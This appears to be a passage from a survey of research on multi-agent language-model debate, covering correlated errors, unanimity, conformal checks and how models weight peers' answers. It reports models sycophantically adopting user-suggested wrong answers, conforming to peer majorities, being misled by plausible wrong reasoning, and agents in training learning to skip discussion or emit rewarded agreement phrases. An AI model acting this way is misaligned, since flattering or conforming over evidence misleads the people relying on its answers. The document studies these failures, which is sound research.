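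Debate can reach the right answer even when every model starts out wrong, which a vote can't, because an agent may write an answer that nobody gave at first. Debate can also improve on a vote when the right answer is present but outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

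### Disagreement and instability

Correlation describes many questions at once. Qiao and colleagues look at a single question and ask how much of a group's uncertainty comes from differences between agents. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero bits when one answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely. If the group's pooled distribution is the average of its members' answer distributions, then

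entropy of the pooled distribution = disagreement between agents + average entropy within agents

The disagreement term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several distributions differ. It is by definition the pooled entropy minus the average entropy, so the equation is always true.

Suppose one agent gives answer A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and another does the reverse. Averaging their distributions gives an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each agent's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between them. If both agents instead gave A half the time and B half the time, the pooled entropy would still be 1 bit, but none of it would come from disagreement. If one then said A and the other said B, the difference would be due to chance.

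Copies of one model have the same answer distribution before they read anything, so one copy's answer alone gives another copy no evidence that it couldn't get by answering the question again itself.

Qiao and colleagues have to estimate the distributions from a few samples, so they can measure disagreement where there is none. If two copies of a model are both evenly split between two answers and each answers five times, the estimated disagreement averages 0.09 bits. Their paper gives the number of samples as five in one place and 16 in another, and this error is much smaller with 16.

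The equation also has no term for the right answer. If both agents become certain of the same mistake, all the uncertainty disappears.

### The theorem on mixed teams

Qiao and colleagues use mutual information to describe when a different model is worth reading. The mutual information between a message and a belief is how much the message reduces uncertainty about that belief, on average. The belief here is φ, the reading agent's hidden view of how to solve the problem. They assume that once the agent has read one message from a copy of itself, a second copy's message adds at most ε of information about φ:

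I(φ; second copy's message | first copy's message) ≤ ε

They call this assumption information saturation and present it as common rather than universal. By their Theorem 3.4, if a different model's message would add at least ε + Δ, replacing the second copy with that model raises the total information by at least Δ.

The information in two messages equals the information in the first plus whatever the second adds. Both teams have the same first message, so its information cancels when one total is subtracted from the other, leaving at least (ε + Δ) − ε = Δ. The theorem therefore adds little to its premise. It shows that a different model helps if it has more to add, but not that different models usually have more to add.

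More information does not necessarily make a reader more accurate. On two-option questions, answers from a peer that is right 10% of the time carry 0.53 bits about the right answer, as much as answers from a peer that is right 90% of the time. A reader who knew the first peer's accuracy could reverse its answers, but a reader who followed them would usually be wrong. The theorem's link to accuracy is weaker still, because φ is the reader's own belief, which may be mistaken.

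### When disagreement became accuracy

Qiao and colleagues ran five-round debates between pairs of agents on competition mathematics, using seven base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama families. There was no final vote, so the results show how each agent's own accuracy changed.

Disagreement between agents generally fell as the debates went on, whether or not accuracy rose. The entropy within agents stayed low or declined in the successful debates, but stayed high or increased in the failures, many of which involved Llama models. The agents in these failed debates moved closer to each other, but each gave less consistent answers. In a third group, the two effects roughly cancelled and accuracy hardly changed.

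Mixed pairs usually began with more disagreement and so had more to gain. But pairs from different families could become unstable, and pairs from the same family that differed in size or generation often did better. Stronger models changed their answers less, so they could anchor a weaker partner.

On five mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen2.5-3B agent gained more from debating a stronger model, Qwen3-4B, than from debating a copy of itself. Its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 39.8% with the copy and from 38.8% to 54.8% with Qwen3-4B. (These figures are from before Qiao and colleagues applied their training method.) But Qwen3-4B was also more accurate, so the weaker agent may simply have adopted its solutions. On grade-school word problems, the weaker agent finished at 87.3%, below the 90.4% that the stronger one scored before any debate.

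The link between stability and success is also partly guaranteed, because each of these problems has one right answer, and an agent that becomes right nearly every time must also become consistent. Low entropy may be as much a result of a good debate as a cause of one. Rising entropy in the failures is more informative, because an agent can also fail by settling firmly on a wrong answer.

### What a unanimous answer is worth

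Unanimity among agents is evidence that their answer is right, but much weaker evidence than the number of agents suggests. In *LLMs as a Jury*, programs passed 95.2% of the time when those from all the models on the panel behaved identically, and 52.9% when the panel split. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and matched the human majority on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

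A single judge on that panel was right about 67.5% of the time. When two independent judges that accurate agree on a question with three equally likely options, they are right about 90% of the time, assuming their errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. So the unanimous verdict of nine models carried roughly as much evidence as agreement between two independent ones, which matches the 2.2 votes given by the formula.

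*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined how often models are right when they agree unanimously after a debate. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered 4,158 ten-option questions in eight subjects, then revised their answers three times. They ended up unanimous on 4,020 questions and were right on 85% of those.

That agreement was better evidence of a correct answer when it was there from the start than when it emerged during debate. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and ended with a unanimous wrong answer on 469 of them (23.9%). Calculated from the published counts, unanimous answers were right 74% to 76% of the time if the models had initially disagreed, and 94% to 95% of the time if they had agreed from the start. Disputed questions are harder, so the debate didn't necessarily cause these errors. But anyone who sees only the final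 answers can't tell the two kinds of agreement apart.

### Conformal checks

Wang and colleagues propose a check that decides when to accept the outcome of a debate and when to ask a person. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of one:

1. Each agent states a probability for every option, and the program averages them.
2. On a calibration set of questions with known answers, the program records how much probability the group gave to the right option.
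3. It picks a cutoff low enough that the right option clears it on about 95% of these questions.
4. On a new question, it keeps every option that clears the cutoff. If only one remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides.

If the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time. This guarantee is an average over questions, so when only one option remains, it may be right less than 95% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance, not to a debate that stops as soon as one option is left.

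The cutoffs show how far debate can inflate confidence. On engineering questions, the program had to keep every option with an average probability of at least 2.5% before the debate and at least 0.5% after it. On law questions, the cutoff fell from 2.0% to 0.3%. After debate in both subjects, the right answer was more often one that the group had almost ruled out. In mathematics, the cutoff stayed at about 25%.

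After the last round, the check flagged an answer if it kept more than one option. It flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. About 96% of the unanimous answers it did not flag were right, compared with 85% of all unanimous answers, but 39% of all unanimous answers would have gone to a person. Results varied widely by subject. In law the check flagged nearly everything, right or wrong, and in mathematics it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong answers.

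A much simpler rule did almost as well. Flagging any answer whose average probability across the group was below 95% caught 79.4% of the wrong answers, but also flagged 26.8% of the right ones. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the agents' probabilities and not just their votes. The conformal method adds the guarantee and a shortlist for the person who decides.

Both methods need questions with known answers to choose a good cutoff, but Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that doesn't need them. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would if they firmly held a misconception.

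### Whether written reasoning carries more

The formula for effective votes counts an answer only as a vote, but debating agents also read one another's reasoning. Reasoning can be valuable even when it comes from a copy. If an agent is looking for the factors of 391 and a copy writes 17 × 23, the agent can multiply the numbers and be certain, so it no longer matters how reliable the copy is or how similar their errors are. An ideal reasoner would have found the factors anyway, but a language model with limited time might not.

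Checking another copy's reasoning works only if the agent can catch mistakes it might have made itself. A copy may find a faulty step just as convincing when reading it as when writing it, so shared errors can affect the checking as well as the answers.

The limited evidence doesn't suggest that reasoning makes agents more independent. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason step by step before voting, r rose from 0.39 to 0.46, their effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. The judges did not read one another's reasoning, though, so the test shows only that reasoning didn't make their votes more diverse. In Qiao and colleagues' debates, agents did read their partner's full solution, but a solution from a copy of the same model still helped far less than one from a stronger model.

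Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, offer a general reason to expect this. They argue that a model's chains of thought come from closely related distributions, so agreement between them may reflect the model rather than the world. They suggest assigning agents opposing roles to draw out arguments that the model would rarely produce unprompted, but they don't test whether this improves accuracy. The adversarial debates run by Hu, Tan and colleagues did worse than a vote.

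A direct test would show agents the same peer answers with and without the reasoning behind them. If reasoning carries extra evidence, agents who can read it should move further towards right answers but should not move further towards wrong ones. A third condition, with reasoning that sounds plausible but doesn't support the answer, would test whether agents respond to the content of an argument or only to its presence.

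## Whether models give other models' answers the right weight

A peer's answer can be strong evidence or almost none, so a good debater has to weigh it accordingly. The latent-concept formula and the urn model each assume a rule for this weighting, but critics expect language models to react to things that aren't evidence, such as who gave an answer.

### Measuring the weight

The weight a model gives a peer's answer is the change in the model's log-odds after reading it. On a two-option question, if the peer is right with probability r, the correct weight is

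log(r / (1 − r))

which is the log-odds of the peer's accuracy. It is 0.41 for a peer that is right 60% of the time, 2.20 for one that is right 90% of the time and zero for one that guesses. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that these are also the best weights for combining independent votes.

The formula can also be used to find how accurate a peer would have to be to justify a given change in belief. Suppose an agent is 70% sure of A, and a peer that is right 60% of the time answers B. The agent's confidence in A should fall to 61%. If it falls to 40%, the log-odds have dropped by 1.25, which would be correct for a peer that is right 78% of the time, so the agent has given the answer too much weight. If the peer is instead right 90% of the time, the agent's confidence should fall to 21%. If it falls only to 60%, the log-odds have dropped by 0.44, which would be correct for a peer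 that is right 61% of the time, so the agent has given the answer too little weight.

If a peer is right with probability r and its errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 options, the correct weight for its answer is log((K − 1)r / (1 − r)). This formula assumes that the peer errs independently of the agent, and the result depends on how the experimenter measures belief.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

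The most direct way to run this test is to tell the model how accurate its source is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told each model the answer and accuracy of another language model. This other model was fictional, so the researchers could choose its answer and set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. They measured each tested model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answer letters, rescaled to match how often it was right, and compared that confidence with the result of Bayes' rule.

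They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer, which they hid by replacing it in the prompt with "xx". The same test can't be run on people, who remember having answered.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B overreacted to disagreement. Advice that matched that answer moved its confidence 1.1 times as far as Bayes' rule required, and contrary advice moved it 2.6 times as far. (These ratios compare changes in probability, not in log-odds.) Contrary advice should change an ideal reasoner's answer half the time when its confidence equals the adviser's accuracy, because the two then cancel. For advisers with 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy, Gemma changed its answer half the time at 77%, 92% and 96% confidence, so it treated the first adviser, which was no better than a coin toss, as if it were right 77% of the time.

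When the model could see its first answer and received no advice, its confidence in that answer was 21 points too high on average. Contrary advice changed its answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the first answer was hidden. After a correction for the confidence boost from seeing its own answer, the model still over-reacted to contrary advice by a factor of two. The two errors partly cancelled, leaving the model about nine points too confident after contrary advice. Both errors can arise in debates that show agents their own previous responses.

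Kumaran and colleagues found the same two errors in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview was also more likely to keep its first answer when that answer was visible, but the researchers couldn't access its probabilities. All three models were released in 2024 or early 2025.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma reasoning models hints on four-option questions and varied the stated accuracy of the source. Raising that accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the weight of a hint, but it added 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, or about 25% and 7% of the correct amount. Both models also moved towards the hinted answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing, and even at lower accuracies, where a hint should count against the answer it names.

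Models may find it harder to use information about reliability than to obtain it. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models had to identify the most reliable of four peers from a record of earlier interactions. Most models succeeded over 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded over 85% of the time. Two small Qwen models succeeded 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, a model can pick the best peer without knowing how much more reliable that peer is than the others, which it would need to know to weight their answers correctly.

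### Flips that happen without peers

In an ordinary debate, nobody tells the agents how accurate their peers are, so experimenters usually count how often agents change their answers, or "flip". A flip is evidence of influence only if it wouldn't have happened anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents flip when they have no peers' answers to read.

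Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately. The researchers took the questions on which the copies disagreed, 1,040 of them with complete records, which gave 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. From the same first answer, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions:

- **Self-reflection:** the agent reconsidered its answer without seeing any peer's.
- **Stance only:** the agent saw its peers' answers.
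- **Full reasoning:** the agent saw its peers' answers and reasoning.

Agents changed their answer in 37.0% of pairs when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw peers' answers and 50.6% when they also saw peers' reasoning. Most of the changes in such a debate could therefore have happened without it. Hao and colleagues use the term "strict conformity" only for agents that kept their answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when alone.

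| What the agent did | Pairs | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Changed only after seeing answers, to a peer's answer | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Changed only after also seeing reasoning, to a peer's answer | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

When models reconsidered alone, they corrected 275 more answers than they spoiled. When they adopted an answer after seeing their peers' choices, they corrected 54 more than they spoiled, but when they adopted one only after reading their peers' reasoning, they spoiled 20 more than they corrected.

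Even the 29.3% figure may overstate the peers' influence. An agent that keeps its answer on one try might have changed it on another. Copies of one model also tend to give the same few answers, so a random change will often match a peer. The rise in the overall flip rate from 37.0% to 46.9% avoids this problem, but it could understate the influence, because peers who agree with an agent may stop it from changing its answer.

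The agents were somewhat more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one. Of the stable agents that began with a wrong answer, 49% had no peer with the right one. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that could gain a right answer from a peer with agents that could lose one, adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. Agents adopted a right answer 33% of the time and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 24% of the time. This doesn't prove that they judged their peers' answers well, because an agent that only counted votes would show the same tendency if it already leaned towards the truth.

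These gains did not improve the majority vote. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.2% after self-reflection and 45.9% after exchanging full reasoning, but the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Compared with self-reflection, exchanging reasoning corrected the majority vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. It also took 57% more tokens.

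Models differ greatly in how often they change their answers when they reconsider alone. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. On GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told simply to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Without a control in which models reconsider alone, researchers can't distinguish an unstable model from one that conforms to other models' answers.

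### When more flips do harm than good

In the debates run by Wynn and colleagues, agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, so their average accuracy fell. Ideal reasoners would not lose accuracy on average, so these agents probably gave their peers' answers the wrong weight, although some of the switches may have been random.

An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when both of its peers disagreed with it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social influence, but a Bayesian would also usually follow two independent, equally reliable peers. Switching is a fault only if the agent has good evidence that it is more reliable than its peers, as GPT-4o-mini would when debating two copies of the much weaker Mistral-7B.

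Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would earn a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This might have stopped agents from agreeing merely to be agreeable, but right-to-wrong flips did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased. All three models in these debates were small and dated from 2023 and 2024.

### Arguments and imitations of arguments

In a separate experiment by Hao and colleagues, one peer gave a wrong answer in one of four ways: the answer by itself, with a claim that it was correct, with generic text that didn't address the problem, or with plausible but wrong reasoning about the question. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

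| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o was 13 percentage points more likely to adopt a peer's answer when it came with text that did nothing to solve the problem than when it was stated alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 12 points less likely to adopt it. DeepSeek's reaction is more sensible, because a peer that offers no real argument has probably not solved the problem. Reasoning specific to the question misled all three models most easily.

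The rates are far higher than in ordinary debate because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. That choice also makes the other two models look better by comparison. The longer messages may have been more persuasive partly because of their length.

### Whose answer it is

When two copies of a model answer separately, neither answer deserves more weight, because both come from the same distribution. An experimenter can therefore look for bias toward either one without knowing how accurate the model is. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) looks for this bias by comparing ordinary debates with debates in which the prompt doesn't reveal which answer was the agent's own.

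The paper extends the urn model from *Debate or Vote*, in which every answer adds 1 to an option's count, by using one weight for the agent's own answer and another for a peer's. Suppose an agent with counts (3, 2) answered A and its peer answered B. If both weights are 1, the counts become (4, 3), and the agent repeats A 57% of the time. If the peer's answer has a weight of 3 instead, the counts become (4, 5), and the agent switches to B 56% of the time.

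The researchers measured how often an agent adopted its single peer's answer and how often it kept its own when the two disagreed. The model predicts that

adoption rate − retention rate = (belief difference + weight difference) / total count

The belief difference is the agent's prior count for the peer's answer minus its prior count for its own. This difference averages to zero between copies of the same model, so any remaining average gap should come from unequal weights.

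Labels shifted agents towards their peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were Mistral-7B on medicine and on grade-school mathematics. On medical questions with labels, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 adopted its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without labels, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%.

Removing the labels reduced harmful switches more than helpful ones. In the same medical test, agents with a right answer became 64% less likely to abandon it for a peer's wrong one, while agents with a wrong answer became only 15% less likely to adopt a peer's right one. The models were not strong by current standards, and the benchmarks were not hard. The newest model was GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025.

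These agents favoured their peers' answers, while those of Kumaran and colleagues favoured their own when they could see them. The instructions may explain the difference. Debate agents are instructed to use their peers' responses to update their answer, whereas Kumaran and colleagues told the model only that it could change its answer if it wanted to.

### How agents are told to regard one another

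Telling agents about their relationship can also change their answers. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements to the prompt about how favourably agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's opinions. The questions and the way agents exchanged answers stayed the same throughout.

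The effect was especially large when a team of three open-weight models debated MMLU-Pro questions. Of the questions on which they first disagreed, the models reached unanimity on 33.8% when the prompt described their influence on one another as fully negative, and on 76.9% when it described that influence as fully positive. The accuracy of these unanimous answers fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. As a share of the disputed questions, unanimous right answers roughly doubled, from 22.6% to 44.9%, while unanimous wrong answers nearly tripled, from 11.2% to 32.0%.

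A statement that a peer is trustworthy could be evidence that it is reliable, and the prompt also told agents to take the relationships into account, so some of this effect is obedience. The effect of stating that all relationships are neutral is harder to justify. That statement lowered both unanimity and accuracy in all 12 comparisons on questions with right answers. Fully positive relationships lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12, compared with no statement. Shen and colleagues used models such as GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, which are also well behind current ones.

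### Yielding when unsure

Conformity also varies with confidence, as a Bayesian's would. Suppose a peer that is right 80% of the time disagrees with an agent. If the agent was 70% sure, it should fall to 37% and switch. If it was 90% sure, it should give the peer's answer the same weight but fall only to 69% and keep its own. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models facing a majority that disagreed with them were also more likely to switch when they were less confident.

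Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured more closely how seven models, including GPT-5.4, weigh a suggested answer against their own. They asked each question 50 or 100 times to see how much the model's answers varied. The model then answered a four-option version, and a user, rather than another model, suggested a new option that was always wrong. Finally, the model had to choose between its own answer and the new option.

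On average, models switched 10% to 29% of the time, depending on the subject, when they had always given the same answer, and 30% to 40% of the time when their answers had varied. The difference was largest for Llama-3.3-70B on economics, which switched 7% of the time when its answers had been consistent and 77% when they had varied. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 14% and 30% on business questions but 17% and 18% on medical diagnosis, where its uncertainty made hardly any difference.

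Models also switched more often when the suggestion was an option they had chosen fairly often on their own, as Bayes' rule would predict. They generally switched more, too, when told that the suggestion came from a senior economist or attending physician. This can be reasonable because experts are usually more reliable, whereas the label "peer" alone doesn't indicate reliability.

Guo and colleagues probably overstate the role of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users that models may acquire in training. They use it to explain every switch by a model that had always given the same answer. But a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and one that accounted for this would have reason to give weight to other models' answers.

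The benefit of advice therefore depends on the model receiving it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models and found that the best policy for each depended on more than the source's reliability. In eight of them, a wrong answer from the source lowered accuracy once the model was competent enough at the task. Wrong answers can mislead even an ideal reasoner, but it would never lose accuracy on average from a source whose reliability it knew. Five of the models did, within some range of competence, when the source's errors were near misses, no matter how reliable the source was.

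### The size of the majority

Bayes' rule also predicts that each peer that changes sides should move an agent's log-odds, even if most peers still disagree with the agent. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied how many of seven peers sided with the model against a wrong answer. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 7.1% of the time with no allies, 6.0% with one, 4.3% with two and 1.3% with three. Models with up to 4 billion parameters stayed between 25% and 29% with up to two allies, then fell to 15.2% with three and 3.5% with four. The larger models responded to each additional ally, while the smaller ones acted more as if they were following the majority.

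Adding more peers who agree has less effect. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all the frontier models tested conformed, but ten peers often had no more influence than five. If the peers were independent, ten should have twice the weight of five. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, equal influence would be nearly right, because five peers would count as 1.7 independent votes and ten as 1.8. Neither assumption explains why models in many tests followed five peers more often than ten. The models conformed readily to answers close to their own and hardly at all to distant ones, which makes sense if they already thought the close answers more likely.

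The weight models give other models' answers also depends on the type of question. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that 23 open-weight models abandoned a right answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of fact-recall questions when a group unanimously gave a wrong one. Some of this difference may be rational. Peers who guess independently will seldom all give the same name or date, so unanimity is stronger evidence on recall questions than on multiple-choice ones.

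Language models, even recent ones, differ in how much weight they give other models' answers. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to a majority was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for a Llama model.

### Certainty after answering

Recent models can also rarely change their positions. In Qian's opinion debates, agents debating in pairs changed their chosen option in only 4% to 5% of turns. Qian then took pairs of different models and secretly told one agent in each pair to oppose the other. The other agent switched in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debate. Qwen3.8-27B's endorsement of the wording of its earlier position did weaken, so the objection had some effect.

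Opinion questions have no correct weight against which to judge the models, but the probabilities of their output words suggest why they rarely changed their answers. Before the debate, Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option an average probability of 45.9%, and Inkling, another open-weight model, gave its own 77.7%. Once they had stated their answers and begun to debate, these averages rose to 93.0% and 98.7%. Qian attributes the rise to the models having stated an answer. If that is right, it is the same error that Kumaran and colleagues found in older models.

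Such a jump can keep an agent from changing its answer even if it gives its peers' answers the right weight. On a two-option question, an agent's confidence should fall from 77.7% to 28% when a peer that is right 90% of the time disagrees. If the agent starts at 98.7%, its confidence should fall only to 89%, so it keeps its answer.

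## Whether better weighting makes debate improve accuracy

Agents that misjudge their peers' answers can lose accuracy in a debate, so better judgment should at least reduce that loss. It is less clear whether better judgment can also make a debate more accurate than a vote. In the urn model, every answer adds the same amount to an agent's counts, and the agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same throughout the debate. Several research groups have tried to change this by giving some answers more influence than others. This can work only if something distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. To be worth running, the debate must also be more accurate than a vote among equally trained models that uses the same amount of computation.

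### When weight goes with correctness

Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It reads one answer from a peer that is also right 60% of the time. If a right answer adds 2 to the counts and a wrong one adds 1, the agent's belief moves to 5/7 or 3/6, and its expected value is

0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.629

The expected belief falls to 0.571 if wrong answers add 2 and right ones add 1, but stays at 0.600 if every answer adds 2. Increasing the weight of every answer equally therefore doesn't change the expected belief.

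For an agent with a belief of p and a total count of S, the expected change from reading one answer is

p(1 − p) × [R/(S + R) − W/(S + W)]

where R is the weight of a right answer and W the weight of a wrong one. When R is larger than W, the belief drifts towards the right answer, which makes it a submartingale. When W is larger, the belief drifts towards the wrong answer.

The agents have no labels showing which answers are correct, so they cannot set their weights this way directly. They need a signal that correlates with correctness, and the easiest one to obtain is the number of agents that gave each answer.

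### Freezing right answers and following the majority

Choi and colleagues first tested what a perfect signal would achieve. In their "oracle" debates, the program checks each response against the answer key, and an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five rounds, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate. (The paper's main comparison puts ordinary debate at 70.5%, because it lists a lower score on formal logic.)

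The paper presents the oracle as an upper bound, since nobody has the answer key in practice. It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from debating. An agent that has a 60% chance of being right on each independent attempt, and stops once it is right, will succeed within six attempts 99.6% of the time without reading its peers' answers. A control group of agents that answered again alone under the same freezing rule would show how much the peers contributed.

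The other two rules use the majority's answer instead of the answer key. Under the "conformist" rule, an agent whose answer matches the previous round's majority keeps it. Under the "follower" rule, each agent adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise responds as usual. Debates under both rules scored about 76.3% after two rounds. After five rounds, the conformist debates scored 75.2% and the follower debates 75.8%. All of these scores are higher than ordinary debate's but lower than the 76.9% from a vote on the first answers, which takes far less computation.

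After five rounds, the conformist rule was 22 points better than ordinary debate on arithmetic and 8 points better on grade-school word problems, while results on the other five benchmarks hardly changed. Ordinary debate had fallen furthest behind the vote on those same two benchmarks, so the rule seems mainly to have stopped agents from abandoning good answers.

The urn model suggests why it is hard to improve on a vote by giving the majority more weight. If five agents with counts (3, 2) read all five answers and count those on the majority side double, their expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 62.3%. But if they start at 40%, it falls to 37.7%. The rule amplifies whichever answer the majority favours, and a vote already uses that information.

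### More varied first answers

A different approach is to change the answers that the debate starts from. The method in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* samples ten responses to each question and picks five that include as many different answers as possible. Unlike Estornell and Liu's diversity pruning, it doesn't change the later rounds.

This raised the chance that at least one of the five starting answers was right from 79.2% to 91.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.2% to 90.3% with Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen figures are a little hard to believe, because the average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. About three-quarters of the added answers would have to be right, which is a lot for answers that five ordinary samples had missed.

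Selecting for variety can also reduce accuracy. If eight of the ten sampled answers are A, one is B and one is C, the selected five must include B and C, so A's share falls from 80% to at most 60%. This helps if B or C is right but hurts if A is right.

The paper proves that varied initial answers improve debate if the chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises. The proof depends heavily on that condition, which is doubtful across a mixed set of questions because the paper also reports that agents give more varied answers on harder benchmarks, where they are less likely to be right. The paper illustrates the condition with the probability that at least one of several candidate answers is right, but agents can still reject a right answer that appears in the debate. In ordinary debates, the correlation between initial variety and the gain from debating was 0.07 for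 Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Both correlations are statistically significant with 26,624 cases, but variety explains less than 1% of the variation in gain.

Neither the method nor a vote needs training. For a fair comparison at similar compute, the vote should at least count all ten sampled answers, but the paper's baseline counts only five.

### Confidence as a weight

In the second method from *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, each agent attaches a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer, and its peers take the score into account. In the theory, an answer adds its confidence to the urn instead of 1. The paper proves that, for identical agents that all read one another, an agent's belief in the right answer is a submartingale if confidence is positively correlated with correctness.

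The theorem is nearly right. Suppose wrong answers always have a weight of 1.8, while right answers have a weight of 4 half the time and almost zero the other half. Right answers have the higher average weight, so the theorem's condition holds. Yet an agent with counts (3, 2) that reads one such answer has an expected belief of 59.0%, down from 60%. If two such agents both read both answers, it falls to 58.7%. (The theorem limits weights to 1, but dividing all the weights and counts by 4 gives the same result.)

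The proof wrongly treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. Extra weight has a diminishing effect, so an answer with weight 4 moves a belief less than twice as far as one with weight 2. The conclusion does follow from the stronger condition that right answers are more likely than wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence.

A more practical difficulty is that the condition has to hold within each question. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 9 on easy questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 3 on hard ones, where it is right 30% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning it matches how often the model is right. But debating agents all face the same question. If they all report 9, or all report 3, confidence gives right answers no advantage over wrong ones and the belief doesn't drift. If a misconception makes agents more confident in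 wrong answers than in right ones, the belief drifts away from the right answer.

The researchers trained the confidence scores with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. One stage rewarded high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. On a set of hard questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 21.7 to 15.3 points for Qwen and from 25.7 to 16.7 for Llama. The chance that a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one rose from 58% to 75% for Qwen and from 64% to 76% for Llama. These figures compare answers to different questions, so they don't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within a debate.

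A second stage trained the models to revise their answers after reading their peers' answers and scores, with rewards for accuracy and calibration. At first the agents learned to skip the discussion and output only a final answer. The researchers then rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", which encourages agents to mention their peers but not necessarily to assess them.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over six benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, science and general knowledge.

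| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied answers, trained without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied answers and trained confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Debate with trained confidence beat the vote by 1.2 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama. But the vote appears to use the untrained models, and the first stage of training alone made both models about one point more accurate on the hard questions. A vote among the trained models might therefore close much of the gap, even without the extra computation that the debate used. A fairer comparison is with agents trained in the same way but without confidence, which debate with confidence beat by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

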